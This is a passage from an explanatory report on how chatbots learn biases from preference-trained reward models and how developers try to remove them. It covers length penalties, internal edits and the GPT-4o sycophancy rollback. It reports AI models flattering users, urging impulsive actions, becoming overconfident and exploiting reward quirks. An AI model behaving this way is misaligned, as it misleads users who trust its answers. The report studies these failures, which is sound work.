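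Under the authority model, a shared bias is even harder to recognize, because it looks like a clear mandate. If nine out of ten representative raters choose a confident answer without noticing that its date is wrong, the developer sees a nearly unanimous vote. The developer could show the raters the treaty and ask again. Those who still chose the confident answer would be deciding how the chatbot should talk. The developer would have some reason to follow their choice, but would still have to correct the date.

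## Methods for removing a learned bias, and what each one assumes

A developer can try to remove an unwanted learned tendency from the comparisons, the reward model's scores or its internal calculations. In every case, someone has to decide which feature of an answer should stop counting. For length, that decision is often written as a single number in the training code.

### Changing the instructions and the comparisons

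The developer can rewrite the raters' instructions, for example by telling them to choose the shorter of two equally informative answers. This works for padding that raters notice, but an instruction to mark down false statements doesn't help a rater who can't recognize one. New instructions also don't change the comparisons already collected, so the developer has to discard those or correct them some other way.

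The developer can add pairs of answers that it has altered and labeled itself instead of collecting new ratings. To reduce a preference for length, it could pad an answer and label the original as the better one. This assumes that the padding adds nothing useful, which is a safe assumption if it only repeats the answer but less safe if it explains something.

Liu and colleagues tested this approach as a baseline for their own method. They built pairs around named attributes such as length and confidence, mixed them with ordinary comparisons, and further trained five existing reward models on the mixture. Average accuracy rose by 2.0 to 4.2 percentage points on three tests where style can mislead a reward model.

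RRM, a causal method from 2025, works without a list of attributes. It pairs each prompt with answers written for other prompts and always marks those answers as losing. If the prompt is about a treaty, a long, confident answer about tomatoes loses to a short one about the treaty, so the reward model can't rely on length or tone to pick the winner. Lamparth and colleagues point out that RRM's guarantee holds only if its causal diagram is correct and an answer written for another prompt always deserves to lose. That rule doesn't teach the reward model how long a relevant answer should be, though few people would dispute the rule itself. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a version of RRM raised average accuracy by 4.2 to 4.8 points.

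### Taking length out of the score

The simplest correction to the reward charges the chatbot for every token:

$$r' = r - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

The constant λ is the number of points deducted per 100 tokens. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested a version that deducts 0.001 points per character, a figure from earlier research. An answer with 1,000 extra characters then loses one more point than the shorter answer. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the longer answer would have to be good enough to win 73% of the time before the deduction to tie after it. The comparisons can't show whether this deduction is the right size, because that depends on how much extra reading an improvement is worth.

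A developer can also build a reward model that gives each answer two scores, one for quality and one for length:

$$r = r_{\text{quality}} + r_{\text{length}}$$

ODIN (2024) trains a reward model to give each answer two scores, one for length and one for quality. The two scores together have to predict raters' choices, but the developer trains the chatbot only on the quality score. This method assumes that training can separate quality from length. If detailed answers are usually long, some of the credit for detail may go into the length score, which the developer then discards.

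Information-based methods, such as one that Miao and colleagues published in 2024, limit how much information about an answer the reward model can use, with the aim of keeping what helps predict raters' choices and dropping the rest. This can remove accidental patterns without anyone naming them first. But a bias that most raters share also helps predict their choices, so the method tends to keep it.

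Subtraction uses data to set the size of the deduction. The developer estimates how much the reward model's scores depend on a feature and subtracts that amount. Lamparth and colleagues write it as

$$\tilde{R}'(x,y) = \tilde{R}(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where R̃ is the original score for answer y to prompt x, φᵢ is how much of feature i the answer has, and gᵢ is the slope of the scores on that feature, with the other measured features held fixed.

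Suppose a reward model scores the three tomato answers. The developer finds that its scores rise by 0.3 points per 100 words on one set of answers, and by 0.5 points on another set with more questions that call for detail.

| Answer | Words | Original score | After subtracting 0.3 per 100 words | After subtracting 0.5 per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 150 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Long, two extra facts | 400 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
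| Long, repetitive | 400 | 1.6 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

With the smaller slope, the repetitive answer drops below the short one and the useful answer still ranks first. With the larger slope, the useful answer also drops below the short one. Both slopes could accurately describe how much scores rise with length, but the developer needs to know how much they should rise.

The choice of data also matters in practice. Huang and colleagues published a method in 2025 that fits a flexible curve instead of a straight line, and Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models. On AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 when answers to all the prompts were pooled. That figure makes the bias look nearly gone, but training and best-of-several selection compare answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newer reward models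 now favored shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. On grade-school math problems, all five ended up favoring longer answers.

### Editing the reward model from the inside

Before it scores an answer, a reward model turns the text into a long list of numbers, h. Fein and colleagues look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a bias. For length, they average h over wordy correct answers and over concise correct answers to the same math problems. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is the direction p. They then remove the part of h that lies along it:

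$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

At α = 1, this removes the whole component. The method doesn't assume that the reward model favors length, so it can also help one that penalizes length too much. In the old DeBERTa model, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07 on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models. In one of the newer models, which had learned to penalize wordiness, the correlation rose slightly.

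Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues don't consider this a meaningful loss, but they allowed for a drop of up to 5 points, which is about the spread among the five best reward models on that ranking. When they used the corrected reward models to pick the best of 64 answers, accuracy on math problems rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Shinoda and colleagues intervene earlier in the calculation, at individual neurons, the small units whose outputs combine to produce the score. Their method, CIRM, works while the reward model is scoring answers and needs no retraining. They list five features: length, paragraph breaks, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. Using 500 examples, they find the neurons whose activity rises or falls most consistently with each feature. They then fix those neurons at their median activity, m*, and compare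 two answers by

$$r(x_1, m^*) - r(x_2, m^*)$$

This is meant to estimate how the answers would compare if they were alike in all five respects. It works only if the chosen neurons carry no other useful information. The researchers select neurons by correlation, so a neuron that tracks length may also track detail.

BiasReducer, which Liu and colleagues published in September 2026, edits the last step of the reward model, where a list of weights w turns h into a score. For each attribute a, they estimate a direction C that varies with it, then change the weights:

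$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C$$

(The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) If C points the same way as p and the strengths match, this gives the same scores as Fein and colleagues' edit, because removing a direction from the weights has the same effect on a weighted sum as removing it from h. The methods differ mainly in how they find the direction and choose the edit's strength. BiasReducer chooses the strength that changes scores most without reducing agreement with existing comparisons by more than a set amount. This limit protects useful preferences, but it also protects any bias shared by the raters who made those comparisons.

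BiasReducer chooses suitable edits for each new dataset from seven attributes that the researchers named: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. Liu and colleagues' claim that nobody has to specify the target bias in advance therefore applies only within that list. The method favors edits for attributes on which the scores depend strongly, without using data on which answers people preferred. It could therefore select a strong dependence on length for removal even on questions where users want detail and that dependence might be appropriate.

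The version that combines several edits raised average accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard part of RM-Bench, from 32.8% to 50.8% on the Arena style-conflict test, and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench. The gains on the first two tests could come from removing a bias or from introducing the opposite one. In every Arena pair, people had preferred the shorter answer, so a reward model that always chose the shorter one would score 100%. A reward model that always chose the plainer answer would likewise score 100% on the hard part of RM-Bench.

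Liu and colleagues trained two small chatbots, each with an original and an edited reward model, and used Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. Qwen3-4B's answers grew from 274 words to 331 with the original reward model, but only to 285 with the edited one. Its quality rating was also higher with the edited model (4.53 out of 10, against 4.29). For Llama-3.2-3B, quality was about the same with either reward model, but wordiness and sycophancy were lower with the edited one. The main results don't include the chatbots' stated confidence or their accuracy on factual questions.

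The evidence for all three editing methods comes from small models that anyone can download (B stands for billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts):

| Method | What it edits | Reward models tested | How the researchers used the edited scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues | The internal representation of an answer | Five, up to 8B | To pick the best of 64 answers |
| CIRM, by Shinoda and colleagues | Under 2% of neurons | Two, 2B and 7B | To label comparisons for training 8B and 9B chatbots |
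| BiasReducer, by Liu and colleagues | The final scoring weights | Five, from 1.7B to 8B | To pick answers and train 3B and 4B chatbots |

### When a correction goes too far

Fein and colleagues cite an observation by Bu and colleagues, in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025), that methods for removing length bias often overcorrect and lead to worse results after training. The harm is probably greatest on prompts that call for a long answer.

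Shinoda and colleagues' results show the same problem. RM-Bench has an easy part, where the better answer is also the more stylish one, and a hard part, where it is the plainer one. This is how one of their reward models, FsfairX, did with each correction:

| Correction | Accuracy, easy part | Accuracy, hard part | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
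| Subtracting a fitted curve | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| CIRM | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Subtracting the curve raised accuracy by 30 points on the hard part and lowered it by 29 on the easy part, leaving overall accuracy the same. The reward model had switched from favoring stylish answers to favoring plain ones.

Shinoda and colleagues present CIRM as a way to avoid such trade-offs. With FsfairX, CIRM avoided them mostly by changing very little, adjusting only about 1,900 of 2.2 million neurons. The plain length penalty did better overall, both here and on RewardBench, where it raised accuracy from 86.7% to 89.7%, compared with 86.8% for CIRM.

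A correction can improve one measure and worsen another. Shinoda and colleagues used their other reward model, GRM, to label comparisons and trained a Llama chatbot on them. Adding the length penalty made the chatbot's answers 28% shorter. Its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 47.5% to 40.2%, but its length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.5% to 44.5%. Whether a developer considers this an improvement depends on whether they think readers wanted the extra detail. CIRM raised both win rates for this chatbot, but with GRM and a Gemma chatbot, it slightly lowered the ordinary win rate.

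Overcorrection can also remove useful information. The AllenAI reward model's confidence direction contained both a bias and information about correctness. When Fein and colleagues removed half of this direction in a test with confidence labels, the correlation between the model's favored label and correctness rose from 0.27 to 0.33, but it fell to 0.10 when they removed all of it.

For sycophancy, no tested strength of the edit worked well. Any strength that made reward models agree less with users who were wrong also made them agree less with users who were right, or caused other problems. Agreement is a fault only when the user is mistaken, so a correction that treats all agreement as spurious will also penalize correct answers.

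A developer can test whether a correction is merely too strong by applying only part of it. Lamparth and colleagues suggest subtracting c × gᵢφᵢ for values of c between 0 and 1, then training a chatbot with each value. If some partial correction improves the chatbot's true performance, the full one was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried useful information.

### How a length penalty made a chatbot overconfident

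A correction can reduce the bias it targets but increase another. Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution" and demonstrate it with a length penalty.

They added the penalty to the 600-step training run described earlier, which used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an 8B Skywork reward model and prompts from the public UltraFeedback collection. They deducted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and ran each setting four times from different random starting points.

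| Measure | No length penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open questions | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU, multiple choice | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, and sycophancy did not change significantly. But the chatbot became more confident while getting more open-ended questions wrong, and its confidence became a less reliable guide to whether it was right. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged the penalty a success and missed these problems.

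Training without the penalty had left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the change, though it is less clear how. Lamparth and colleagues note that penalizing length discourages hedging, which adds words and already lowers reward model scores. Accuracy may have fallen for a different reason, such as the chatbot having less room to work out an answer. Instructing the original chatbot to give shorter answers, without further training, would help to separate these explanations. The experiment used only one small chatbot and one reward model, and a gentler penalty might do less damage.

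### What counts as a successful correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by whether the trained chatbot's true reward (the real value of its answers) goes up or down, and whether the chatbot shows more or less of some other spurious feature.

| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
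| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

There are five outcomes, counting the two kinds of substitution as one. The Llama experiment is classed as harmful substitution, using accuracy on open questions as a proxy for true reward. The outcome can also depend on the data used to fit the correction, as in the tomato example, where two estimates of the same slope led to different rankings.

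To use this table, a developer has to know which features are spurious. Under the definition given earlier, a feature is spurious if it doesn't affect an answer's expected true reward once the prompt and the other measured features are fixed. The comparisons don't include the true reward, so a developer who deducts points for length is making an assumption about it. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who targets a feature for removal declares it spurious, whether or not preference data could confirm it.

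### What tests on fixed answers cannot show

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, for example by measuring how often it ranks the better answer first. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can reliably distinguish success from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer in the set.

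The reason is that the result also depends on the chatbot the developer starts with. In the simplest mathematical case, where the score is a weighted sum of features that follow bell curves, removing the reward for length changes the trained chatbot's average confidence by

$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{g \times \text{Cov}(\text{length},\ \text{confidence})}{\beta}$$

The covariance measures how length and confidence vary together in the starting chatbot's answers. Suppose g is 0.3 points per 100 words and β is 0.1. If length and confidence are unrelated, the covariance is 0 and confidence doesn't change. If the chatbot hedges more in its longer answers, with a covariance of −0.02, its average confidence rises by 0.06, because favoring longer answers had also favored hedged ones.

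The reward model, the correction and the test answers are the same for both chatbots, so every test score is too. The proof constructs four such cases, which differ only in the starting chatbot and end in the four different outcomes. Identical test results can therefore come with different outcomes, though the proof doesn't establish how often this happens.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that developers can tell these outcomes apart by examining answers from chatbots trained with and without the correction. They recommend using at least two starting chatbots and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. Developers should also report how much the correction changes the spread of scores, since a narrower spread has the same effect as a stronger penalty on drift.

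Sycophancy belongs on the list because it can vary with length. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers from eight models to posts about personal conflicts. Reddit users had judged each poster to be at fault. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter on average than those that didn't, after accounting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favor sycophancy, although it didn't measurably do so in their training run.

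Even this test covers only the features somebody thought to measure, and it needs a measure of true reward. Accuracy can serve as that measure for trivia questions, but a developer who corrects for length in gardening advice has to decide how much the extra detail is worth before they can tell whether the correction worked or went too far.

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases learned from preferences. None reported enough to certify a success by their standard. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting. These include two methods that failed in some of their own retests, one of them Fein and colleagues'. Another 12 tested the resulting chatbot's answers and found an improvement, but didn't report what happened to a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining 13 didn't measure the change in true reward at that stage. Many of these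 corrections may still have worked, since a missing measurement isn't evidence of failure. But none of the 30 measured whether the chatbot had become more confident, the side effect that appeared in the Llama experiment.

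## What developers have published and changed: written rules and the GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long document on how they want their models to behave, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. Outsiders can compare a learned tendency with these documents, and not just with the ratings that produced it.

### What OpenAI's Model Spec asks for

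OpenAI (2025) presents the Model Spec as an outline of its models' "intended behavior". In the October 27, 2025 version, the company adds that the models in its products don't yet fully match it. A gap between the document and ChatGPT's behavior therefore doesn't show that OpenAI was insincere in writing it.

Each rule has a level of authority, which determines who can set it aside. A user-level rule applies unless a user, or a business that has built a product on the model, explicitly asks for something else. Context alone can override a guideline. For example, asking the chatbot to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing.

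| Topic | What OpenAI wants from the chatbot | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Keep the facts the same however the user asks, and give constructive criticism | An explicit instruction |
| Factual accuracy | Get every factual claim right, and leave out inessential details it is unsure of | An explicit instruction |
| Uncertainty | Express doubt when it should affect what the user does | Context |
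| Succinctness | Write clear, succinct answers | Context |

Under OpenAI's rule against sycophancy, the facts in a chatbot's answer shouldn't depend on the user's opinion. On questions of judgment or taste, the chatbot should explain its view and offer honest criticism. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks about a haiku that doesn't follow the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The chatbot may praise the imagery, but it breaks the rule if it never mentions the syllable count. The chatbot also shouldn't tell white lies to make someone feel better.

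In another example, a user shares a definition of the Electoral College and says they feel it's "kind of bad". One reply calls the definition great and says it needs no changes. OpenAI labels this reply sycophantic, even though it contradicts the user. So OpenAI's idea of sycophancy includes empty praise as well as agreement, and a test that only checks whether a chatbot sides with the user would miss some sycophantic replies.

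Because the rule is user-level, a user can apparently get nothing but praise, but only by explicitly asking for it. A rater who picks a flattering answer because the user would enjoy it is therefore applying a standard that OpenAI has rejected, even if the rater is right about that.

For uncertainty, OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. A confident right answer
2. A hedged right answer
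3. No answer
4. A hedged wrong answer
5. A confident wrong answer

OpenAI ranks a hedged right answer second and a confident wrong answer last, so raters who prefer the confident wrong year for the treaty to the hedged right one contradict its ranking. But raters who mark down a hedge on a correct answer agree with OpenAI. In one of its examples, a user asks for a well-known MD5 hash, a code computed from a piece of text. OpenAI says a reply that gives the right code but adds "If I remember correctly" has "minor issues". The tendency of reward models to give hedged answers lower scores is therefore partly what OpenAI wants. It becomes an error when it also lowers the scores of answers whose hedges the user needed.

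The ranking doesn't settle how sure the chatbot must be before it drops the hedge, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one above it. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and the chatbot has probability p of being right. Its expected points are

$$\text{confident: } 4p \qquad \text{hedged: } 3p + (1-p) = 1 + 2p \qquad \text{no answer: } 2$$

A confident answer scores best on average when the chatbot is more than 50% sure, and no answer scores best when it is less than 50% sure, so hedging is never the best choice. Now suppose a confident wrong answer loses 4 points instead of earning none. A confident answer then earns an average of 8p − 4 points, where p is the chance that it is right, and the chatbot should hedge whenever it is between 50% and 83% sure. Both sets of points fit OpenAI's ranking, so two raters could follow the ranking and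 still disagree about most hedges.

OpenAI's rule of thumb is that the chatbot should express doubt whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does, and take more care when a mistake could have serious consequences. The rule doesn't include numbers, so raters have to judge how much more a hedge about a drug dose is worth than the same hedge about film trivia.

In its guideline on length, OpenAI asks for succinct answers with judicious use of bold text and lists. In a separate passage, it asks for longer answers for complicated topics and step-by-step advice, and shorter ones for casual chat and questions with simple factual answers. An answer can also break the rule by being too short, such as a reply of "about 100" with no explanation when a user asks how many piano tuners there are in Chicago.

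These rules count against the tomato answer that repeated itself for 400 words, since repetition isn't succinct, but they support a longer answer that adds useful steps. Neither passage specifies a word count or how useful an extra fact must be to include it. The rater who likes the long answer with one minor extra fact and the editor who would cut that fact could therefore both cite the Model Spec.

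### How the Model Spec has changed

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024. Its list of default behaviors, reproduced in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, includes expressing uncertainty and being "thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits", but has no item on sycophancy. By February 2025, the Model Spec included "Don't be sycophantic" as a user-level rule, according to the headings listed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI therefore had a written rule against sycophancy about two months before it released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

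OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe several later revisions. In September 2025, the company expanded its guidance on the chatbot's default personality and made some changes in response to public input gathered through a process called Collective Alignment, so people outside the company have had some influence on what it says it intends. In October 2025, it added examples in which the chatbot acknowledges a distressed user's feelings without reinforcing false beliefs, and a section that discourages emotional reliance on the chatbot.

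On August 18, 2026, OpenAI updated its written rules to clarify how the chatbot should handle false or unsupported premises, such as a misconception that a user states as fact. It also removed guidance for models that don't reason before they answer. A passage of this kind in the October 2025 version let those models work through a hard problem in the answer itself, because avoiding mistakes mattered more than being direct. Whether a long, rambling answer was a fault could therefore depend on the model.

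OpenAI has also tested how well its models follow the Model Spec. In earlier generations, models that reason before they answer complied clearly more often than models that don't, such as GPT-4o and GPT-5 Instant. The later GPT-5 models all scored in the mid-to-high 80s. The company expected some improvement simply because it had revised the rules after training the older models. These overall scores don't show how often a model flattered someone or dropped a hedge it should have kept.

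### A reward for sycophancy under Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude also explicitly discourages sycophancy. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) turned that constitution into a reward model and found that a written rule doesn't always carry over into the model.

They first had Claude Opus 4.7 break the constitution into 329 behaviors that a grader could score separately. About 60% came from the constitution's sections on avoiding harm and being helpful. The list includes overstating certainty and has separate items for feedback that is too harsh and feedback that is too soft, so a developer can penalize flattery without rewarding rudeness.

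Sycophancy was hard to score. The first version of the item looked for signs such as praise, but some work deserves praise. In the revised version, the grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new answer and checks whether the model's verdict has changed. A chatbot that calls a good poem good whatever the user thinks would pass, but one that calls every definition great might also pass, and OpenAI would count that as sycophantic.

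Next, the researchers had a language model score and rank a set of answers, using the constitution as a guide for the ranking. They kept 89 behaviors, mostly ones that varied enough to be informative, and fitted a weighted sum:

$$r = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

Here sₖ is an answer's score on behavior k, and the weights wₖ are chosen so that r predicts the rankings. A positive weight means that answers with more of that behavior tended to rank higher when the other scores were equal.

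Gaebler and colleagues did this with three openly available models, each of which did its own scoring and ranking. The weight on sycophancy was negative for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and near zero for Qwen3 14B. It was positive for Google's Gemma 3 12B, which means Gemma's rankings rewarded sycophancy even though the constitution guiding them discourages it.

The rankings came from AI models, so this result isn't evidence about human raters, although Gemma may have learned to favor sycophancy from human writing or ratings earlier in its training. The result also comes from only one of the three models. With 89 related behaviors in the sum, some of the weight on sycophancy could reflect a good quality that no other behavior captured, just as the weight on length in the Arena rankings could partly reflect useful content.

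Still, the researchers could see the weight and change it, which they couldn't have done with an ordinary reward model. They penalized sycophancy, selected the highest-scoring answer to each prompt and trained the models on those answers. Then they asked each model to rate the same piece of writing out of five, once after the user said they liked it and once after they said they disliked it. The stronger penalties substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. The difference also shrank for arguments, although the training had used only poems and math solutions. Some difference remained, partly because the grading was imprecise.

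They also fitted a version that could not give a positive weight to any behavior the constitution discourages, and got similar results. A developer could use this to guard against errors nobody has noticed yet, as long as the behavior is on the list.

In a further test, the researchers added gender stereotypes to the preference data. Ordinary reward models passed the stereotypes on to the chatbots' job recommendations, while the weighted sum mostly did not. Its list included an item for treating people differently by gender, but no item recorded which gender benefited, so it had little means of learning to favor the stereotype. The same limitation could also keep it from learning a good preference that the list leaves out.

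The researchers could tell from the constitution whether the weight on sycophancy should be positive or negative, but not how large it should be. Gaebler and colleagues say their method doesn't determine which priorities a model should have.

### The Llama 4 version that Meta entered on LMArena

In April 2025, Meta advertised a high ranking for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The ranked model was an experimental chat version that differed from the one Meta had released for download and may have been tuned to voters' tastes. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized for human preference. It also published more than 2,000 of the votes and said that style and tone had been an important factor in them. The downloadable version later ranked far lower.

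Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants, and that this one was optimized for chat and also did well on LMArena. Its announcement had described the model as an experimental chat version. Meta also denied a separate accusation that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions.

If Meta's reply is right, Meta wanted a pleasant chat style from that version, and voters who preferred that style were rewarding what the company intended. But Meta released a different model, so it's harder to say that voters' preferences defined what it wanted from Llama 4 in general. Without training details, it's also unclear whether Meta tuned the experimental version on votes or just made a chatty model that voters liked.

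### The GPT-4o update

A clearer failure followed when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, OpenAI says that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and that it had not intended this.

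OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, which reflect whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec, and liked by users. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can sometimes favor more agreeable answers.

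The people clicking those buttons were users, not raters hired to check answers. They had written the prompts themselves, had no rating instructions, and judged single answers instead of comparing two. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. That would fit this case, but OpenAI didn't publish a comparison that could test it.

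OpenAI believes that the changes in the GPT-4o update together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It doesn't say what that signal consisted of. If it included hired raters' comparisons, those raters were helping to limit sycophancy. The case is therefore poor evidence that errors by hired raters make chatbots sycophantic, although people often cite it as such.

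Reweighting can have this effect even if each signal still scores the same answer higher. Suppose, in an invented example, that the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below an honest one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 points above. The chatbot flatters 20% of the time before training, and the strength of the penalty on drift, β, is 0.1.

| Weight on primary signal | Weight on thumbs signal | Flattering answer's combined lead | Flattery after training |
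|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | −0.22 | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | +0.10 | 40% |

The primary signal penalizes flattery by the same amount in both rows. Each signal could also look sensible when tested alone, which is close to OpenAI's account that each change in the update had looked beneficial individually.

### Why OpenAI released it

The update passed most of OpenAI's tests. It generally did well on offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

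OpenAI has staff who know the Model Spec well talk to each new model, a step it informally calls "vibe checks". Several of these expert testers were concerned about the change in tone and style in the GPT-4o update, and some said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

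OpenAI followed the favorable numbers rather than the testers' impressions, a choice it later called wrong.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it must have seemed. OpenAI says the measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences, and how much people use the model. If training had taught the model to earn thumbs-up clicks by pleasing people, it would probably earn more of them in the test too. The test could show that users liked the new model, but not whether they liked it for good reasons. The expert testers were the only check here that used a different standard, and OpenAI had little besides their intuition to weigh against the test results.

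OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days after the release. By Sunday, April 27, it had decided the model wasn't behaving as expected. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. If so, part of the flattery came from instructions rather than the rewards. That would help explain why a new system prompt could mitigate so much of it overnight, though an instruction can also suppress a habit learned in training. OpenAI calls its own explanation an early assessment, and adds that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of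 a broad effect. What OpenAI changed and when is clear from its account, but there is only suggestive evidence of how much the thumbs signal contributed.

In its first statement on the update, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up on advice to quit a job, for example, records what the user thought when they read it, before they could know whether quitting would turn out to be a good idea.

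OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and give hands-on testing more weight.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.
- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

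None of these was a promise to stop training on users' clicks. OpenAI still considers user feedback critical, but says it is its responsibility "to interpret that feedback correctly".

### Warmth and length since the rollback

Many users were attached to GPT-4o's manner even without the April update. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, people complained that the new model was cold, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It then made GPT-5 warmer and said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026.

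These users may have wanted friendliness without flattery, since a chatbot can be friendly and still correct a mistake. But friendliness and flattery may be hard to separate in training. Gaebler and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which reports that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A developer who responds to requests for warmth therefore has to check for sycophancy too, as OpenAI said it had.

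OpenAI has kept adjusting tone and length since then:

| Date | Model | Change that OpenAI described |
|---|---|---|
| January 22, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | A more conversational default personality |
| February 10, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | A more measured tone, with the most important information first |
| March 3, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer unnecessary caveats and less overly declarative phrasing |
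| March 16, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers, such as "If you want…" |
| May 28, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer answers that are too long or full of bullet points |

The March 3 update tried to reduce both needless caveats and overconfident phrasing. This fits the Model Spec's ranking, under which either can be a fault, and it's harder than simply making the model more or less confident. OpenAI said the update directly reflected user feedback on problems that benchmarks don't always reveal. Its release notes included no figures for these changes, so it's hard to tell how large they were or whether they had side effects.

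In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model that it had released less than a week earlier to improve the length of answers, because automatic monitoring had detected more content flags. The company didn't say whether it had wanted longer or shorter answers, or how the new length was connected with the flags. This may be another case in which adjusting length also changed something else, as when a length penalty made a small Llama chatbot overconfident.

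User preferences can also differ depending on how a developer measures them. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning because it had observed that users prefer faster responses. Scale AI had found in 2025 that users tended to vote for the answer that took longer to load. Both could be true if people dislike waiting but think better of an answer they have waited for. OpenAI also lets people choose how long the model thinks, how warm it sounds and how many emoji it uses. When people change these settings, OpenAI does not have to infer their tastes from clicks, but it still has to choose the defaults for everyone else.

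## What a correction shows about what the developer intended

OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days of releasing it, which suggests that the company never wanted a chatbot that flattered people. The same reasoning could apply to any tendency that a model learns from ratings and its developer later removes.

This inference is too broad as it stands, because removing a change shows only that the developer preferred the model without it, and the developer can have several reasons for that. The April update also included changes meant to help ChatGPT make better use of memory and fresher data. The rollback removed those too, but that doesn't mean OpenAI had never wanted ChatGPT to use fresher data.

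### Other reasons for removing a tendency

The developer may have wanted the tendency at first and then changed its mind. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company removed something it had asked for along with something it hadn't. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward it had used to train the "Nerdy" personality, a style ChatGPT users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, that reward tended to score answers higher if they contained "goblin" or "gremlin".

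OpenAI deliberately created the Nerdy personality, using a prompt that told the model to be playful, but nobody at the company had asked for goblins. It retired the personality in March 2026 and also removed the reward that favored goblins. An outsider who knew only about these two removals couldn't tell that OpenAI had intended the personality but not the goblins.

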